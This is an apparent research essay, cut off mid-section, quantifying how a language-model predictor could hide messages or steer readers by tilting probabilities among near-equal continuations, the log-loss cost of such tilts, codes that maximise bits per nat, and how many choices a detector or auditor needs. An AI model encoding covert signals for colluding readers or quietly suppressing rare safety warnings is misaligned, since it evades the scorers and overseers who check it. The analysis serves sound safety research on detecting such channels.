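# How much hidden information a predictor can carry in its choices among near-equally likely continuations

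## What is being scored, and where could a signal hide?

A probabilistic predictor assigns a probability to each thing that might come next, such as tomorrow's weather, the result of an election, or the next word of a sentence. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are probabilistic predictors. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a program picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A continuation is a possible next token, sentence or answer. Often one continuation is far more likely than the rest, but when several are almost equally likely, favouring one of them barely affects the accuracy of the prediction. That preference could still steer people who act on the text, or carry a message to someone who knows what to look for. We can use information theory to quantify both possibilities,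 provided we are clear about what the training score measures and what it leaves out.

Suppose a text breaks off at "The best supplier for this order is". The evidence might leave equally likely names to choose from, either two at 50% each or ten at 10% each.

### Log loss and its excess

Log loss, the usual score for training language models to predict text, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next. A predictor that gave the right name a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats. The loss is 2.303 nats at 10%, zero at 100%, and infinite at 0%. Using base 2 logarithms instead gives the loss in bits, and one nat is 1.443 bits. Claude Shannon set out both units in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A choice between two equally likely names is one bit, and a choice among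 ten is about 3.32 bits, which Shannon called a decimal digit.

The score depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the text continues with the third name on the shortlist, the loss is the same however the predictor spread its remaining probability over the other nine. Statisticians call such a score strictly local, and Dawid and Musio (2014) note in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that this property essentially characterises the log score.

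One outcome says little about a predictor, so the theory works with expected loss. Write p for the probabilities that the evidence supports. For a Bayesian predictor this is the posterior predictive: the average of what all the competing hypotheses predict, each weighted by its probability given the data. Write q for the distribution that the predictor reports. With sums running over all continuations x:

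Expected loss of q = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Expected loss of p = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) = H(p)

Difference = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = D(p||q)

H(p) is the entropy, the loss that remains even when the report is perfect. It is 0.693 nats for the two names and 2.303 for the ten. D(p||q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the excess log loss from reporting q instead of p. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) gives the identity in this form and calls this excess "regret".

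The excess is never negative. Because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, the negative of the excess, Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0, and it equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere. So p is the only distribution that minimises expected log loss, which is why we call it the honest distribution. It can still be badly wrong about the world if it is based on thin or misleading data.

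Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only an honest forecast minimizes its expected value. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes this property as "honesty is the best policy". In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Excess log loss is always D(p||q), with the honest distribution p first and the reported distribution q second. If the predictor in the two-supplier example reports 90% and 10% where 50% and 50% would be honest, the excess log loss is 0.511 nats, while the reverse divergence, D(q||p), is 0.368 nats. If it reports 100% and 0%, the excess log loss is infinite, because the name given 0% turns up half the time, but the reverse divergence is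 only 0.693 nats.

AI safety researchers care about this arithmetic because some proposals for non-agentic predictors, which are meant to answer questions without pursuing goals, base part of their safety case on the loss having a single minimiser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes one such design, called Scientist AI, argues that only the uniquely correct answer is possible at the global optimum, and warns that several equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes. It also acknowledges that a real network will only approximate the optimum. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires an objective whose only minimiser is the Bayesian posterior, then raises what it calls the non-asymptotic question of whether training can pass through dangerous predictors before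 the loss reaches its minimum. Real training stops short of that minimum, so it matters how much hidden information a predictor could carry within the remaining excess loss.

### Bias and message

A tilt is a shift of probability from some continuations to others. Suppose the predictor reports 60% for supplier A and 40% for supplier B on every order, when the honest figures are equal. Over a thousand orders, buyers who follow the generated text will choose A about 600 times instead of 500. The tilt changes what buyers do even if nobody is cooperating with the predictor, but it transmits no message. A reader who sees "A" learns nothing about any hidden fact, because the tilt would have been the same whatever that fact was.

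Shannon's theory starts from the point that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages, and a communication system has to work for each of them. Suppose the message is a hidden variable M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When M is 0, the predictor reports 70% for supplier A and 30% for supplier B. When M is 1, it reports the reverse. Averaged over both values of M, each supplier still appears half the time, so a tally of recommendations shows no favouritism. But a reader who knows the code can learn something about M from each recommendation.

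Mutual information measures how much. It is the entropy of the output minus the entropy that remains once the message is known:

I(M;X) = H(X) − H(X|M)

In the example, the name X has an entropy of one bit for someone who doesn't know M and 0.881 bits for someone who does. The difference, 0.119 bits, is how much one name reveals about M on average. If M completely determined the name, the difference would be one bit. Under the constant 60/40 tilt, it is zero. Dawid and Musio state the general rule that, for a strictly proper score, this measure of dependence is zero only when the two variables are independent.

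The same number can also be read as a reduction in forecasting loss. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) derives mutual information from the log score in this way, as the reduction in expected loss from seeing one variable when forecasting the other. Before reading the text, the best forecast of M is even odds, with an expected loss of one bit. After one name, the expected loss falls to 0.881 bits. The penalty for a tilt and the information it carries are both differences in log loss, so they have the same unit and their ratio is a pure number. With Brier's score, the penalty would be a squared difference of probabilities, and the two could not be compared this directly.

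Whether a bias counts as a message depends on what the reader is unsure of. If a reader knows that a text came from one of two predictors, only one of which has a constant tilt toward A, then the tilt carries information about which predictor wrote the text. The hidden variable is then the predictor's identity, and the same formula applies.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on what a signal means, as Shannon intended. A bit that records a coin toss counts the same as one that tells another system to ignore a safety check. The measure limits how much a signal could convey. Whether anything harmful fits within that limit is a separate question. A signal may also carry far less than the limit allows. In Shannon's teletype example, each of the 32 symbols can carry at most five bits, though actual traffic may carry less. Likewise, the choice of one name from the shortlist of ten can carry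 up to 3.32 bits but will usually carry none.

### Three places for a choice

A preference can enter between the evidence and the final text through the reported probabilities, the random draw or the rule for releasing an answer.

Log loss scores the reported probabilities. During training on existing text, the network computes a distribution, the training program looks up the probability of the token that followed, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A tilt that moves q away from p, like the tilts toward A and B above, raises the expected loss by exactly D(p||q).

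The random draw comes later, when the system generates text. It is commonly pictured as a line from 0 to 1, on which each continuation takes up a length equal to its probability. The software picks a random number in that range and outputs the continuation on which it lands. With two equally likely suppliers, any number below 0.5 gives A. With ten, the first decimal digit determines the name. Shannon built one of his specimen texts similarly, using a published table of random numbers to choose among five letters at 20% each. A different page of the table would have produced different letters from the same probabilities.

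Log loss does not depend on that random number. A report of exactly 50/50 is the only one that minimizes the loss, and it does not determine which name will appear. Someone could therefore replace the random numbers with numbers that carry a message, without changing the loss on the training text. We can call this a controlled draw. Reinforcement learning is different because the reward depends on text that the model itself has generated.

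Some systems apply a release rule instead of drawing an answer at random. The simplest rule outputs the answer with the highest probability. If the predictor reports 50.01% for A and 49.99% for B, the rule outputs A every time. On the shortlist of ten, a name can win with barely more than 10%, as long as each of the other nine has less. The theory doesn't determine which answer to output at an exact tie. Dawid and Musio, in describing how any decision problem gives rise to a proper score, choose arbitrarily among equally good acts.

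Other rules compare a probability with a threshold. Bengio and colleagues build a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. Near that threshold, a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. Log loss scores the estimate but not the step from estimate to decision, which the surrounding software carries out. Bengio and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the trained predictor, the output that the system deploys, and the predictor with its guardrail attached. A claim about the trained predictor's loss does not automatically apply to the other two.

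### The scorer and the reader

How well a signal is hidden depends on who is looking. A scorer, such as the training program or an auditor with access to the model's numbers, has the reported probabilities and the outcomes. A reader has only the text. The reader may be a member of the public, a colluding person or another AI system, and may or may not know how the signal is encoded.

A 70/30 tilt is much more visible to the scorer than to the reader. The scorer sees the 70% figure after a single query, while the reader gets one name, which could easily have come up under honest odds, and has to build up evidence over many choices. With a controlled draw, a reader who has the code has the advantage, because the names themselves can carry the signal while the reported probabilities stay honest and give the scorer nothing to object to. Where a release rule applies, the reader sees only whether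 the probability fell above or below a threshold.

The scorer also cannot observe p in the data. The average loss on test texts is easy to compute, but it combines entropy with excess. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* points out that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists, so there is no simple way to subtract it. Comparing two predictors' average scores on the same outcomes cancels the entropy and estimates the difference in their excess, but the excess of the better one remains unknown. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this comparison as the way to choose between forecasters. In the supplier cases, p is given by assumption and the sums are exact. For a real language model, p is unknown, and a small deliberate tilt can look just like ordinary estimation error.

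## How much loss does a small bias cost?

In the two-supplier case, where the honest odds are 50/50, reporting 51% for A and 49% for B raises a predictor's expected loss from 0.6931 nats to 0.6933. The increase is small because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The tilted report scores 0.0198 nats better than the honest one when A occurs and 0.0202 nats worse when B occurs. Since A and B are equally likely, the average increase in loss is half the difference, about 0.0002 nats.

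### The quadratic cost of a tilt

The same cancellation occurs for any pair of continuations. Suppose the predictor moves probability d from continuation j to continuation i and leaves the rest alone. Only those two contribute to the divergence:

D(p||q) = −pᵢ ln(1 + d/pᵢ) − pⱼ ln(1 − d/pⱼ)

When t is small, ln(1 + t) is close to t − t²/2. With that substitution, the first term becomes −d + d²/(2pᵢ) and the second becomes d + d²/(2pⱼ). The terms in d cancel, which leaves

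D(p||q) ≈ ½ d² (1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ)

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) give the general version in *Information Theory*. For a small change in a distribution, the divergence is approximately the square of the change times half the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the log probabilities respond to the change. For a finite list of continuations, the Fisher information consists of the reciprocals of the probabilities, and these give the two fractions.

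For an even two-way choice, both reciprocals are 2, so the added loss is about 2d². The exact figure, −½ ln(1 − 4d²), is slightly higher. On the shortlist of ten names at 10% each, moving one percentage point from one name to another adds about 0.001 nats, five times as much as in the two-way case, because a point is a larger fraction of 10% than of 50%.

We can measure the tilt's influence by running the honest and the tilted predictor with the same random numbers. The honest one outputs A for any number below 0.50, and the tilted one for any number below 0.51. Their outputs differ only when the number falls in between, so the tilt changes one choice in a hundred on average. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that no other way of pairing the two sets of outputs would make them differ less often. At each choice, a tilt of d therefore changes the output with probability d and adds 2d² nats of expected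 loss, which gives 1/(2d) changed choices per nat.

| Tilt at an even choice | Excess log loss (nats) | Choices moved per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.0002 | 50 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.0050 | 10 |
| 25 percentage points | 0.144 | 1.7 |

Halving a small tilt doubles its influence per nat of loss, so influence per nat grows without limit as the tilt shrinks. A tilt of a tenth of a percentage point changes 500 choices per nat. But it changes only one choice in a thousand, so the predictor must make half a million choices before the loss adds up to one nat. The table covers only influence; the number of bits a reader could decode is related to loss differently.

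### Rare and impossible continuations

The quadratic formula assumes that d is small compared with both probabilities. Suppose a continuation has an honest probability of 0.001, and the predictor adds one percentage point to it and lowers all the others proportionally. The formula gives an added loss of 0.050 nats, but the exact figure is about 0.0077. The formula fails because the reported probability is now eleven times the honest one. The exact added loss is still 38 times what the same one-point shift would cause at an even choice.

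Adding a percentage point of probability to a continuation that cannot occur raises the loss by 0.010 nats. In this case the increase is proportional to d instead of d², because the predictor lowers the probability of continuations that do occur, and the continuation it favors never occurs to offset the loss. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the first-order increase is zero exactly when the tilt puts no probability on impossible outcomes.

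Assigning zero probability to a possible continuation makes the expected log loss infinite, however rare the continuation is, but the loss grows very slowly as the assigned probability approaches zero. Suppose one supplier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a safety warning. Reporting half that chance adds about 0.0002 nats to the expected loss, the same as reporting 51% for an even choice. Reporting one in a trillion adds only about 0.02 nats. Log loss is therefore a weak safeguard against a predictor that almost completely suppresses a rare warning.

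### Shifting an average

Someone who wants to steer buyers may care less about any one name than about an average, such as the price or the delivery time. Let f(x) be a number attached to each continuation, with variance σ² under p. When s is small, the cheapest way to shift the mean of f by s costs about

s²/(2σ²)

The even choice is a special case. If f is 1 for supplier A and 0 for supplier B, its variance is ¼ and the formula gives 2d² again.

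Suppose the ten suppliers on the shortlist deliver in one, two, three and so on up to ten days. With equal probabilities, the mean is 5.5 days and the variance is 8.25. Cutting the mean to five days adds about 0.015 nats to the loss. To keep the increase this small, the predictor multiplies each probability by a factor that falls steadily with delivery time, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The fastest supplier rises from 10% to about 13%, the slowest drops to about 7.5%, and those in the middle barely change. If the predictor instead reached the same mean by taking probability only from the slowest supplier and giving it to the fastest, it would have to move 5.6 percentage points, which would add 0.037 nats.

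The smoother method, exponential tilting, makes q(x) proportional to p(x)e^(λf(x)), where the constant λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* summarizes the theory as "tilting trades mean for divergence". Polyanskiy and Wu prove that, among all distributions with a given mean of f, the exponentially tilted one has the smallest D(q||p).

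Excess log loss is the reverse divergence, D(p||q). The distribution that minimizes it has a slightly different form, p(x)/(1 + β(f(x) − m)), where m is the target mean and the constant β makes the probabilities add up to one. For small shifts the two forms are almost identical and both give a loss of s²/(2σ²), so the difference matters only for large shifts.

The same rule appears in work on tuning language models with rewards. Developers often train a model to produce text that a separate reward model scores highly, while limiting its divergence from the original model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the average reward can rise by at most √(2σ² × divergence), which is the rule above solved for s. The bound holds if extreme rewards are no more common under the original model than a normal distribution with variance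 σ² would allow. Heavier tails can permit larger gains. Mroueh set out to explain the experimental finding by Gao and colleagues (2023) that reward rises as the square root of the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the same square-root limit for a system that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

This literature also measures D(q||p), and the order of the arguments matters a great deal when the tilt is strong. Mroueh bounds the divergence in both directions for a system that keeps the highest-reward answer of N. With two answers, D(q||p) is at most 0.19 nats and the excess log loss is at most 0.31. With sixteen, the bounds are 1.8 and 12.2 nats. A predictor that reported such a strong preference as its forecast would incur a large excess log loss, because it would give very little probability to low-reward answers that still appear in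 real text.

### Pinsker's inequality

The quadratic formula is only an approximation. Pinsker's inequality provides a limit that holds for tilts of any size:

D(p||q) ≥ 2 TV(p,q)²

TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the tilt moves. It equals the sum of the increases over all the continuations that gain probability. Moving a total probability of d adds at least 2d² nats of loss, however many continuations there are. Equivalently, a predictor with an excess loss of L nats can move at most √(L/2), which is 7.1 percentage points for an excess of 0.01 nats.

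Polyanskiy and Wu prove this by reducing the problem to a two-way choice. They put all the continuations that gain probability in one group and the rest in another. Grouping cannot increase the divergence, and this grouping leaves the total variation unchanged, so it is enough to prove the two-way case. If the first group has honest probability a and reported probability b, the divergence is the integral of (a − t)/(t(1 − t)) as t runs from b to a. Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². The divergence is closest to this bound when a and b are both near one half, where t(1 − t) is close to its maximum. A bias of a given size therefore adds the least loss when the choices are nearly equal.

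Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality holds for either order of the divergence, but it can be loose. The delivery times span nine days, and the inequality would allow an excess of 0.015 nats to shift their mean by 0.78 days, whereas the best tilt shifts it by about half a day. Above two nats, the inequality allows any shift. Polyanskiy and Wu give sharper inequalities that still limit the shift there, because they require the excess to grow without limit as the total variation approaches one.

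### Spreading a fixed loss over many choices

By the chain rule for divergence, the excess loss for a whole text is the sum of the excess losses at each position, averaged over texts drawn from p. This holds even if the tilt at one position depends on the words before it.

A predictor with a total excess of L nats to spend can therefore divide it among n even choices. Setting 2d² equal to L/n gives a tilt of d = √(L/(2n)) at each choice, and the expected number of choices moved is

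nd = √(nL/2)

If one nat of extra loss is spread over 10,000 choices, the predictor can tilt each choice by 0.71 percentage points, which changes about 71 of them. Over 100 choices, the same nat would allow a tilt of about seven points per choice but change only about seven choices. Over a million choices, it would change about 707.

Equal tilts are best only when the choices are alike. Otherwise, the predictor moves the most choices by tilting each in proportion to its variance, which for a two-way choice is the product of the two probabilities. A 90/10 choice has a variance of 0.09 and an even choice 0.25, so the 90/10 choice gets a tilt 36% as large. A word that the context fully determines gets no tilt. If one word in ten is an even choice and the context determines the rest, a text of 10,000 words has 1,000 usable choices, and the predictor can move about 22 of them with one nat.

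Chance variation hides much of this influence. Among 10,000 unbiased choices, the number of As has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so the 71 extra As amount to 1.4 standard deviations. With L fixed, more choices would not make the shift easier to detect, because the shift and the standard deviation both grow with the square root of n and their ratio stays at √(2L).

### How many choices does a detector need?

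Even when p is known, a detector that has only the choices to work from must accumulate evidence over many of them. It can do this by adding up ln [q(x)/p(x)], the log of the ratio between each choice's probability under the tilted odds and its probability under the honest odds. The total equals the log loss of the honest forecast minus that of the tilted forecast on the same choices.

With a one-point tilt, each A adds 0.0198 nats to the total and each B subtracts 0.0202. The total rises by about 0.0002 nats per choice on average if the tilted predictor made the choices, and falls by the same amount if the honest one did. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the tilted predictor more often than a test based on this total. Because the total depends only on the number of As and Bs, the best test is to count them.

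Stein's lemma relates the average evidence per choice, D, to the number of choices, n, that a detector needs. As n grows, the detector's false-alarm rate can fall roughly as e^(−nD) while it still catches nearly every tilted predictor. MIT OpenCourseWare turns this into a rule of thumb that the number of choices needed is the natural logarithm of one over the error rate, divided by D. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9, so a one-point tilt requires roughly 35,000 choices, a five-point tilt about 1,400, and a 25-point tilt about 53.

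The rule is rough because it ignores how often the detector misses a real bias. In 35,000 choices, an unbiased predictor picks A 17,500 times on average, with a standard deviation of 94. The one-point bias adds 350 to that average. If the detector raises an alarm above 17,789 As, it will flag about one unbiased predictor in a thousand and catch the biased one about three times in four. To catch it nine times in ten at the same false-alarm rate, the detector would need about 48,000 choices.

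In this test the tilted predictor makes the choices, so the average evidence is D(q||p), which nearly equals the excess log loss when the tilt is small. A predictor that always outputs A has infinite excess log loss, but a detector still needs ten As in a row before the false-alarm rate drops below 0.001. The evidence is infinite only in the opposite test, which compares the predictor's report with what actually happens, because the first B proves the report wrong.

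These counts also assume that the detector knows which continuation each tilt favours and knows p exactly, which nobody does for real text.

### Total budgets and budgets per token

If the total excess loss is fixed, longer texts don't help the detector. One nat of excess loss spread over any number of even choices gives the detector about one nat of evidence on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between honest and tilted texts is then at most 0.71. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least one minus that distance, which is 0.29 here. With many even choices, a normal approximation gives a smallest possible sum of about 0.48, for example 24% false alarms and 24% misses. The number of choices the predictor changes still grows with the square root of the text's length.

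Training programs usually average the loss over tokens, so a tolerance on that average lets the total extra loss grow with the number of tokens. If the predictor can add c nats of loss at every even choice, it can keep the same tilt of √(c/2) throughout, and the number of choices it moves grows in proportion to the length. At 0.0002 nats per choice, it moves 100 choices out of 10,000 and 10,000 out of a million. The evidence of the tilt also grows in proportion, from two nats to 200. After a million choices, the number of As is 20 standard deviations above the mean expected without the tilt.

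*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) applies the same accounting to a method that adjusts the scores a model assigns to possible tokens. The paper bounds the divergence between two versions of the adjusted model at ε²/4 per token, or Tε²/4 over T tokens, where ε measures the error in the adjustment. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation between the two models' complete texts to ε√(T/8), which grows with the square root of the length. Once the limit reaches one, which takes 10,000 even choices with a one-point tilt, it no longer rules out near-certain detection. To keep the total evidence from growing with the length of the text, a predictor making n choices would have to shrink its tilt in proportion to 1/√n, and its influence would again grow only with √n.

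## How many bits can a reader recover per nat of excess loss?

As a predictor's tilt gets smaller, the number of choices it changes per nat of excess loss grows without limit, but the number of bits a reader recovers per nat does not. Halving a small tilt cuts both the excess loss and the information a reader gets from each choice to about a quarter, so their ratio settles near 1.443 bits per nat. That number is an exact ceiling if we measure the tilt by the divergence D(q||p). Log loss measures it by D(p||q) instead, and a reader can then recover well over 1.443 bits per nat from a predictor that uses strong tilts.

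### Splitting a tilt into message and bias

Suppose the predictor holds a message M and reports a different distribution q_m for each value m. The software then draws the output X with random numbers that the predictor can't influence. Write q̄ for the average of the reports, weighted by how likely each message is. A reader who doesn't know the message sees outputs distributed according to q̄. The following identity holds for any set of reports:

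Average of D(q_m||p) = I(M;X) + D(q̄||p)

To prove it, split the logarithm inside the divergence into two parts:

ln [q_m(x)/p(x)] = ln [q_m(x)/q̄(x)] + ln [q̄(x)/p(x)]

We then average both parts over the messages and the outputs that each report produces. The first part becomes the average divergence of the individual reports from their mean, which is the mutual information. The second part depends on m only through the frequency of each output, q̄(x), so it becomes D(q̄||p). Polyanskiy and Wu call the resulting identity the "golden formula".

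The two terms separate a message from a constant bias. The earlier code that switches between 70/30 and 30/70 averages to the honest 50/50, so all of its divergence, 0.082 nats or 0.119 bits, is message. With the constant 60/40 tilt, all 0.020 nats are bias. If the predictor gives 50/50 for one message and 70/30 for the other, the average divergence is 0.041 nats, of which 0.020 is bias toward supplier A and 0.021 is message.

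Since D(q̄||p) is never negative, the information is at most the average of D(q_m||p). One nat of divergence therefore allows at most one nat (1.443 bits) of information, and this limit is reached only if the tilts cancel out on average.

The ceiling holds for tilts of any size, for any number of messages, and for a reader who shares a secret key with the predictor. It also holds for whole texts, with p and q_m as distributions over complete texts. But it holds only if the random numbers are independent of the message and the message has no bearing on the right answer. If M is a fact about the suppliers that should change the forecast, an honest predictor reveals something about M with no excess loss.

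The ceiling applies to reward tuning, where D(q||p) is the tuned model's divergence from the original. If that divergence is at most 10 nats per answer, the model's tilts can reveal at most 14.4 bits per answer. To decode a message reliably, a reader needs nearly as many bits of information as the message contains. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to mutual information, decoding a ten-bit message with a 1% error rate requires a divergence of at least 6.8 nats.

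### Capacity per unit cost

A predictor that can tilt in only one direction seems to be at a disadvantage, because part of its divergence goes into bias. It can avoid nearly all of that waste by tilting rarely. Sergio Verdú proved the general result in 1990 for channels in which some signals cost more than others. Polyanskiy and Wu motivate it with a space probe that has plenty of time to transmit but a limited battery. If one signal is free, the most information that the sender can convey reliably per unit of cost is

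the largest value of D(P_x||P_0)/c(x) over all the other signals x

where P_0 is the distribution of outputs when the sender uses the free signal, P_x is the distribution under signal x, and c(x) is the cost of x. The formula puts no limit on the number of transmissions.

A predictor incurs no excess loss when it reports its honest distribution p, and every other signal is a tilted report q. If the excess loss from a tilt is D(q||p), the ratio of D(q||p) to excess loss is exactly one for every tilt, so the predictor can get arbitrarily close to 1.443 bits per nat with only one kind of tilt.

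The proof uses a code. In the shortlist example, each of the ten suppliers has an honest probability of 10%. Suppose the predictor can deviate only by raising supplier A to 50%, which lowers the others to about 5.6% each. To send a ten-bit message, it divides a long series of choices into 1,024 blocks, one for each possible message. It raises A to 50% for every choice in the message's block and uses the honest probabilities in the other 1,023. The reader looks for the block with too many As.

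Each tilted choice has a divergence of 0.511 nats, and a ten-bit message is 6.93 nats, so the theoretical minimum is about 14 choices per block. A reader needs more than that to avoid mistakes in a message this short. With 30 choices per block, the tilted block contains 15 As on average and an untilted one contains three, and a reader who picks the block with the most As will be right about 97% of the time. Sending the ten bits takes 1,024 blocks, or 30,720 choices, and the predictor tilts only the 30 choices in one block.

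The same constant appears in radio engineering. Polyanskiy and Wu give Shannon's minimum energy for sending a bit through Gaussian noise as the noise level divided by 1.443. A transmitter approaches this minimum only as the information it sends per transmission shrinks toward zero.

### What changes under log loss

Excess log loss is D(p||q), so the golden formula doesn't apply to it. But D(p||q) and D(q||p) nearly agree for small tilts. Sason and Verdú (2016), in *f-Divergence Inequalities via Functional Domination*, prove that their ratio tends to one as the factors by which the tilt multiplies the probabilities all approach one.

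Strong tilts are another matter, and a simple family of codes shows how far the two can separate. There are k continuations with equal honest probabilities and k equally likely messages. Message m raises continuation m from 1/k to a, and the other k − 1 continuations share the remaining probability equally. Over all the messages, the reports average to p, so there is no bias and the mutual information equals D(q||p). In nats,

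Information = a ln(ka) + (1 − a) ln[k(1 − a)/(k − 1)]

Excess log loss = −(1/k) ln(ka) − (1 − 1/k) ln[k(1 − a)/(k − 1)]

For ten suppliers and a = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the favoured supplier's probability by 5 and each of the others by 0.556, factors whose logarithms are 1.609 and −0.588. The information is 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.511 nats, or 0.737 bits. The excess log loss is −0.1 × 1.609 + 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.368 nats. Dividing 0.737 by 0.368 gives 2.00 bits per nat.

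| Equal continuations (k) | Probability after the tilt (a) | Information (bits) | Excess log loss (nats) | Bits per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.0050 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.144 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.919 | 1.614 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.536 | 1.758 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.209 | 3.821 | 0.84 |
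| 1,000 | 0.50 | 3.984 | 0.685 | 5.8 |

Both formulas contain the same two logarithms, but the information formula weights them by how often each continuation appears in the predictor's output, while the loss formula weights them by how often it appears in real text. In the last row, the favoured continuation makes up half of the output but only a thousandth of real text. The predictor makes room for it by halving the probability of everything else, which adds about ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whenever one of the others occurs. The increase would be about the same with a million continuations instead of a thousand. Greatly overestimating one rare continuation therefore adds little to the log loss, because it takes only a modest share of the probability from each of the others.

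Underestimating a likely option can cause a large loss. If two suppliers are equally likely and the predictor assigns 99% to one, the other gets 1% but still appears half the time, and the loss each time it appears is 4.6 nats. As the first supplier's assigned probability approaches 100%, the loss grows without limit, but the reader can never get more than one bit from a two-way choice.

As a result, the most efficient tilt depends on the number of continuations. For an even two-way choice, the weakest tilt is best, and the ratio falls steadily from 1.443 as the tilt grows. For ten continuations, the ratio peaks at about 2.0 when a is near one half, and for a thousand, it peaks at about 6.0 when a is near one third. Polyanskiy and Wu describe a similar effect in radio channels whose signal strength fluctuates unpredictably. The most energy-efficient codes for those channels put nearly all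 their energy into a few large spikes.

Verdú's theorem also covers log loss, with D(p||q) replacing D(q||p) as the excess loss from a tilt. The highest ratio of information to excess loss is then the largest value of D(q||p)/D(p||q), which can be arbitrarily large. It is infinite if the tilt gives some probability to a continuation that is impossible under p. A small tilt of this kind adds little loss, yet if the continuation appears even once, the reader knows for certain that the predictor was signalling. *Relative entropy in quantum information theory* illustrates the same effect with a student who signals each evening by either making a phone call or not. Not calling is free and a call is unmistakable, so the student can send any number of bits per unit of cost by calling rarely enough.

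Real texts have few strictly impossible continuations, but very rare ones have nearly the same effect. The result in the last row of the table doesn't depend on having a thousand equal continuations. If a predictor raises one continuation from 0.1% to 50% and lowers the others in proportion, the block code gives the same 5.8 bits per nat however probability is divided among the others. A bias of a given size therefore adds the least excess loss in near-equal choices, but a message of a given length can add less elsewhere.

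### A ceiling that depends on the largest increase

A limit on how much the predictor raises any one continuation restores a ceiling. Let r be the largest factor by which any tilt multiplies a probability. Sason and Verdú prove that

D(q||p)/D(p||q) ≤ (r ln r + 1 − r)/(r − 1 − ln r)

Together with the golden formula, this limits the bits per nat of excess log loss to 1.443 times the expression on the right. The limit is 1.49 if no probability rises by more than a factor of 1.1, 1.82 if none more than doubles, and 2.44 if none rises more than fivefold. The ten-way code with a = 0.5 raises the probability of the favoured continuation fivefold and achieves 2.00, fairly close to the 2.44 limit. For large r, the limit grows roughly as the logarithm of r.

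An auditor who can see the reported probabilities could in principle check for large increases, but only with a good estimate of p. That is hard to get for rare continuations, because it is easy to misestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten, and doing so adds almost nothing to the average loss.

### Lautum information

When the tilts average to p, the excess log loss also measures dependence between the message and the output. Mutual information is the divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if independent. Reversing the arguments of that divergence gives the average of D(p||q_m), which is the excess log loss. Palomar and Verdú named this quantity in *Lautum Information* (2008) by spelling "mutual" backwards. In the table above, the third column is mutual information in bits and the fourth is lautum information in nats.

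In one of Palomar and Verdú's interpretations, lautum information is the average extra length of compressed data when the code is designed for two related variables that are in fact independent. This closely fits a predictor that tilts its reports according to a message, because it makes its forecasts as if the message were a clue to the next word. Real text doesn't depend on the message, so treating the message as relevant causes the excess loss. Palomar and Verdú also describe a gambler with a tip about a horse race. Mutual information measures how much faster the gambler's wealth grows if the tip is good, and lautum information measures how much slower it grows if the gambler bets in the same way and the tip is worthless.

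Lautum information is provably at least as large as mutual information for a symmetric two-way choice, which is why no entry for k = 2 in the table exceeds 1.443. The same holds for Gaussian signals but not in general, and the ten-way and thousand-way codes are counterexamples. Lautum information can also be infinite when mutual information is finite, as happens when a predictor's message completely determines its output.

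If the tilts don't average to p, the excess log loss again includes some bias, and there is a way to separate it. Girardi, Oufkir and colleagues (2025), in *Umlaut information*, study the smallest value that the average of D(p||q_m) can take for given reports q_m if we are free to choose p. They prove that the minimum occurs when p is proportional to the geometric mean of the reports, weighted by how likely each message is. Call that distribution g, and call the minimum U, the umlaut information. Substituting g into the definition of the divergence gives a counterpart to the golden formula:

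Average of D(p||q_m) = U + D(p||g)

In the mixed case from earlier, with reports of 50/50 and 70/30, the average excess log loss is 0.0436 nats. The geometric mean of the reports is about 60.4/39.6, so 0.0223 nats is bias. The remaining 0.0213 is the smallest average excess loss the two reports could have under any honest distribution. The message carries 0.0210 nats of information, so the two ways of separating message from bias nearly agree for a tilt of this size.

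### Tilts that real text rarely reaches

A single even choice can't carry more than 1.443 bits per nat of excess log loss, but a series of even choices can if the predictor tilts each one depending on the earlier ones. Suppose a text contains twenty choices between supplier A and supplier B, with both names equally likely each time, so there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of names. The predictor gives a probability of one half to the sequence that corresponds to the message and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. This is the k-way code again, with complete sequences as the continuations. The reader recovers 9.0 bits on average for an excess log loss of 0.693 nats, or 13 bits per nat.

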